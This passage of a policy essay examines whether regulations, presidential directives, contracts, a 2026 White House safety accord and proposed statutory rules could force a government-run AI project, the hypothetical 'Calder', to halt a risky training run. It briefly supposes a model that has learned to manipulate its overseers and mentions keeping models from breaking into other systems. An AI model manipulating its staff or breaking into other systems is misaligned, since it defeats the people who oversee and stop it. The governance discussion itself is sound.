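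**A formal regulation** binds the agency that issued it, including its head, for as long as it stays in force. Lawyers call this the *Accardi* doctrine. Joseph Accardi, an Italian immigrant, had asked the Board of Immigration Appeals to suspend his deportation. Justice Department regulations required the Board to use its own judgment, but Accardi alleged that the attorney general had already circulated a confidential list of "unsavory characters" that included him. In 1954, the Supreme Court held that the attorney general could not dictate the Board's decision while those regulations stood.

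If a regulation said that training above a threshold required the independent approval of Calder's safety officer, a cabinet secretary could not lawfully sign in the officer's place.

The secretary could repeal the regulation, though. During the Watergate scandal, a Justice Department regulation barred the dismissal of the special prosecutor, Archibald Cox, except for extraordinary improprieties. On 20 October 1973, President Nixon ordered the attorney general to fire him anyway. The attorney general refused and resigned, his deputy also refused, and the next in line, Robert Bork, dismissed Cox that evening. Bork withdrew the regulation three days later. A federal judge ruled that the dismissal was illegal because the regulation had still been in force, but Cox did not return.

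Agencies normally have to give public notice and consider public comments before they repeal a regulation. Military and foreign affairs functions are exempt, and a defence agency running Calder would probably claim that exemption. It would also be hard to find somebody who could sue. Courts require a personal injury, which a member of the public with a tiny share of a global risk would struggle to show. An engineer whom the agency had fired for refusing to break the regulation would have a much better case.

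A presidential directive can reach every agency at once, but the president can change it at any time. The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), issued that October under a memorandum called NSM-25, was such a directive for military and intelligence uses of AI.

The framework prohibited some uses outright, such as removing human involvement from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. For other "high-impact" uses, agencies had to assess the risks, test the system in realistic conditions and, where practicable, have somebody outside its development team evaluate it. Agencies were not supposed to use the system if the benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh" the remaining risks. This rule was closer to paragraph IV than anything in the nuclear launch rules, although it weighed risk against benefit, while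 paragraph IV sets a limit on risk.

Each agency's chief AI officer could waive these practices for a particular system for up to a year and renew the waiver. AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, a copy of the framework's text, lists the permitted grounds, including that following a practice would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". An official who thought a rival was close behind could easily describe a safety assessment that way.

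The framework required the chief AI officer to justify each waiver in writing, and to tell the head of the department and the president's national security adviser within three days. The officer could not delegate the decision. Departments also had to publish the total number of waivers every year. But these checks all operated inside the executive branch, and according to a footnote, the framework gave nobody a right to enforce it in court.

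It would have done little for Calder's unfinished model in any case. The rules mostly covered the use of AI and excluded basic and applied research unless its purpose was to develop a particular application for the agency.

The framework is almost certainly no longer in force. On 5 June 2026, when it was a little over nineteen months old, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), one sentence of which "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 "and associated guidance". The memorandum doesn't name the framework, but NSM-25 had ordered officials to write it, so it is hard to see what else "associated guidance" would mean. In a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the White House said that NSM-25 had burdened the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates" and left the military dependent on single suppliers.

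The new memorandum gave officials 90 days to write a replacement policy for AI in national security systems, along with a classified annex. It makes commanders and agency heads responsible for obeying the law. A commander accountable for an AI system's mistakes has a reason to test it carefully. But the memorandum itself sets no level of risk at which anybody has to stop, and it gives nobody a right to enforce it.

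The privacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accuses the memorandum of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights. Nguyen and Horowitz are more favourable in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, finds more continuity than change, but doubts that people will trust this White House to carry it out. Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, points out that nobody has settled who decides what counts as a lawful use, and wants Congress to write the main safeguards into law. The question of who decides would matter even more at Calder, where the people interpreting the law would also want the model.

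**An internal policy** covers one department. For example, the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires senior officials to review certain weapons before development and again before use. The 2023 version lets the deputy defence secretary waive the review for "urgent military need". NSPM-11 ordered an update within 90 days. Calder's old safety framework would also be an internal policy if an agency simply adopted it. It would bind the engineers' immediate managers, but the agency's leaders could quickly rewrite it.

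**A contract** involves a party outside the chain of command. A private Calder could agree to build a model for the Pentagon on the condition that it may stop if the risk exceeds a threshold. If officials then demanded that it continue, they would be breaking the contract. But the usual remedy when the government breaks a contract is money. Calder might get compensation in a special court years later, while the government kept the model. And if the government later bought Calder, it would control both parties and could drop the condition.

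The Pentagon might also refuse such a condition. NSPM-11 directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that the military depends on, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy. The law firm Crowell & Moring advises clients in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) that the memorandum's principles will probably become contract requirements. A right to abandon an unfinished model might be compatible with those principles, since nobody depends on it yet, but a right to withdraw a finished one would be much harder to get.

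A contract with an outsider would survive a purchase better. Calder could promise to pay a university or foundation a large sum if it trained a model above a threshold. That wouldn't stop a determined government, and if the government ordered the training under the Defense Production Act, the Act's liability shield might cancel the debt. Still, somebody outside the government would have a reason to ask what Calder was doing.

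### The White House accord

The September White House accord is a newer pledge than the Commitments. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical threats. It also ensures that models do not break into other systems.
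2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

This is more specific than paragraph VI, which doesn't mention auditors or boards. It may not change much at first, because the companies already had several of these practices (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*).

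None of the four layers includes a duty to stop. The closest is the duty to fix problems that the controls and audits identify. Calder's residual risk is such a problem, and a conscientious board committee might conclude that halting the run was the only way to fix it. But a less conscientious committee could record that work on new safeguards was continuing and let the training go on. Paragraph IV is the stronger promise because it covers the case in which no safeguard works.

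The accord doesn't bind the government either, even though Trump signed it. He called it "morally binding", and that might well influence a chief executive who signed on camera. But the accord, like the Seoul promise, gives an engineer no legal ground for refusing an order.

After a takeover, the "independent" committee would consist of the government's own appointees, if Calder still had a board at all.

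The signatories accepted that turning the accord into law may eventually make sense. Duball quotes Mark Zuckerberg calling the accord "a start", but also reports that Trump still opposes federal legislation and that Congress is at an impasse. According to Deutscher, Trump was also considering a ten-person AI safety committee. A president can dissolve a committee that he created on his own.

### Rules for a state AI project

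Hastings-Woodhouse draws on interviews with experts to propose rules for a state project. These rules would give people at every level some power to refuse.

Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run, much as anyone on a Toyota production line can stop it by pulling a cord. A designated colleague would carry out the halt, and would stay away from the model while on duty in case it had learned to manipulate people. The staff member who called the halt might have to justify it in writing within an hour, and longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. These requirements would reduce the danger of sabotage by someone who only claimed to be worried about safety. The president could also order a halt.

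A board of technical experts would decide whether to end a long pause. Before the project resumed training, its engineers would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk is acceptably low. They would also need one before starting a new model, moving it from the first stage of training to the next, using it internally or giving it access to more systems. Each step would require the approval of a supermajority of the board, so doubtful members could block the project by withholding their votes.

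Here the people who want the model have to persuade the board to let them continue, whereas Calder's safety officer has to persuade a superior to stop. Calder's engineers could not persuade the board with a risk of 3 in 1,000 and no safeguards left, unless it had accepted a higher threshold. The paper concedes that nobody yet knows how to write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, and concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary.

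Staff who disagreed with a decision could use a formal dissent process modelled on one at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where a three-person panel reviews each case, ideally with members from outside the employee's chain of command. Someone else could argue the case to keep the employee anonymous. According to the paper, government bodies have occasionally retaliated against dissenters despite rules against it, and nobody has tested whether whistleblower law covers such a process.

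One team would estimate the project's risks but have no part in managing them. That could have helped with Calder's rival, because the officials who wanted the model would not have produced the estimates. The team would still depend on intelligence agencies for information about foreign programmes.

Whoever issues the rules can withdraw them, so a board the president created by directive would be no safer than the 2024 framework. This is why Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to give the board its powers by law. Congress could repeal that law, but it would need a majority in both houses and either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto, which would be difficult to do in secret.

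A president could also leave the law unchanged and replace the board with one that approves everything. In recent years the Supreme Court has strengthened the president's power to dismiss members of independent bodies, and the inspectors general lost their jobs even though a judge thought the dismissals were unlawful. The supermajority rule would slow the president down by requiring more replacements. Senate confirmation would slow the process further if Congress required it and barred temporary appointments.

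The objection is correct that such rules can be withdrawn, but they may still be useful if withdrawing them is slow and public. After Bork dismissed Cox, a great outcry led the Justice Department to appoint another special prosecutor within two weeks, and it soon promised not to dismiss him without the agreement of congressional leaders. That prosecutor took Nixon to the Supreme Court over the White House tapes. The Court noted that the attorney general could have revoked the regulation giving the prosecutor his authority but had not, and it ruled against the president.

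A secret AI project would produce no such outcry unless somebody told the public. Congress could require the president to publish any change to the project's stopping rules and wait sixty days before it took effect. An order to resume training during those sixty days would be unlawful. Calder's engineers could then refuse to restart the run, and those covered by whistleblower law would have a legal defence if the agency tried to fire them.
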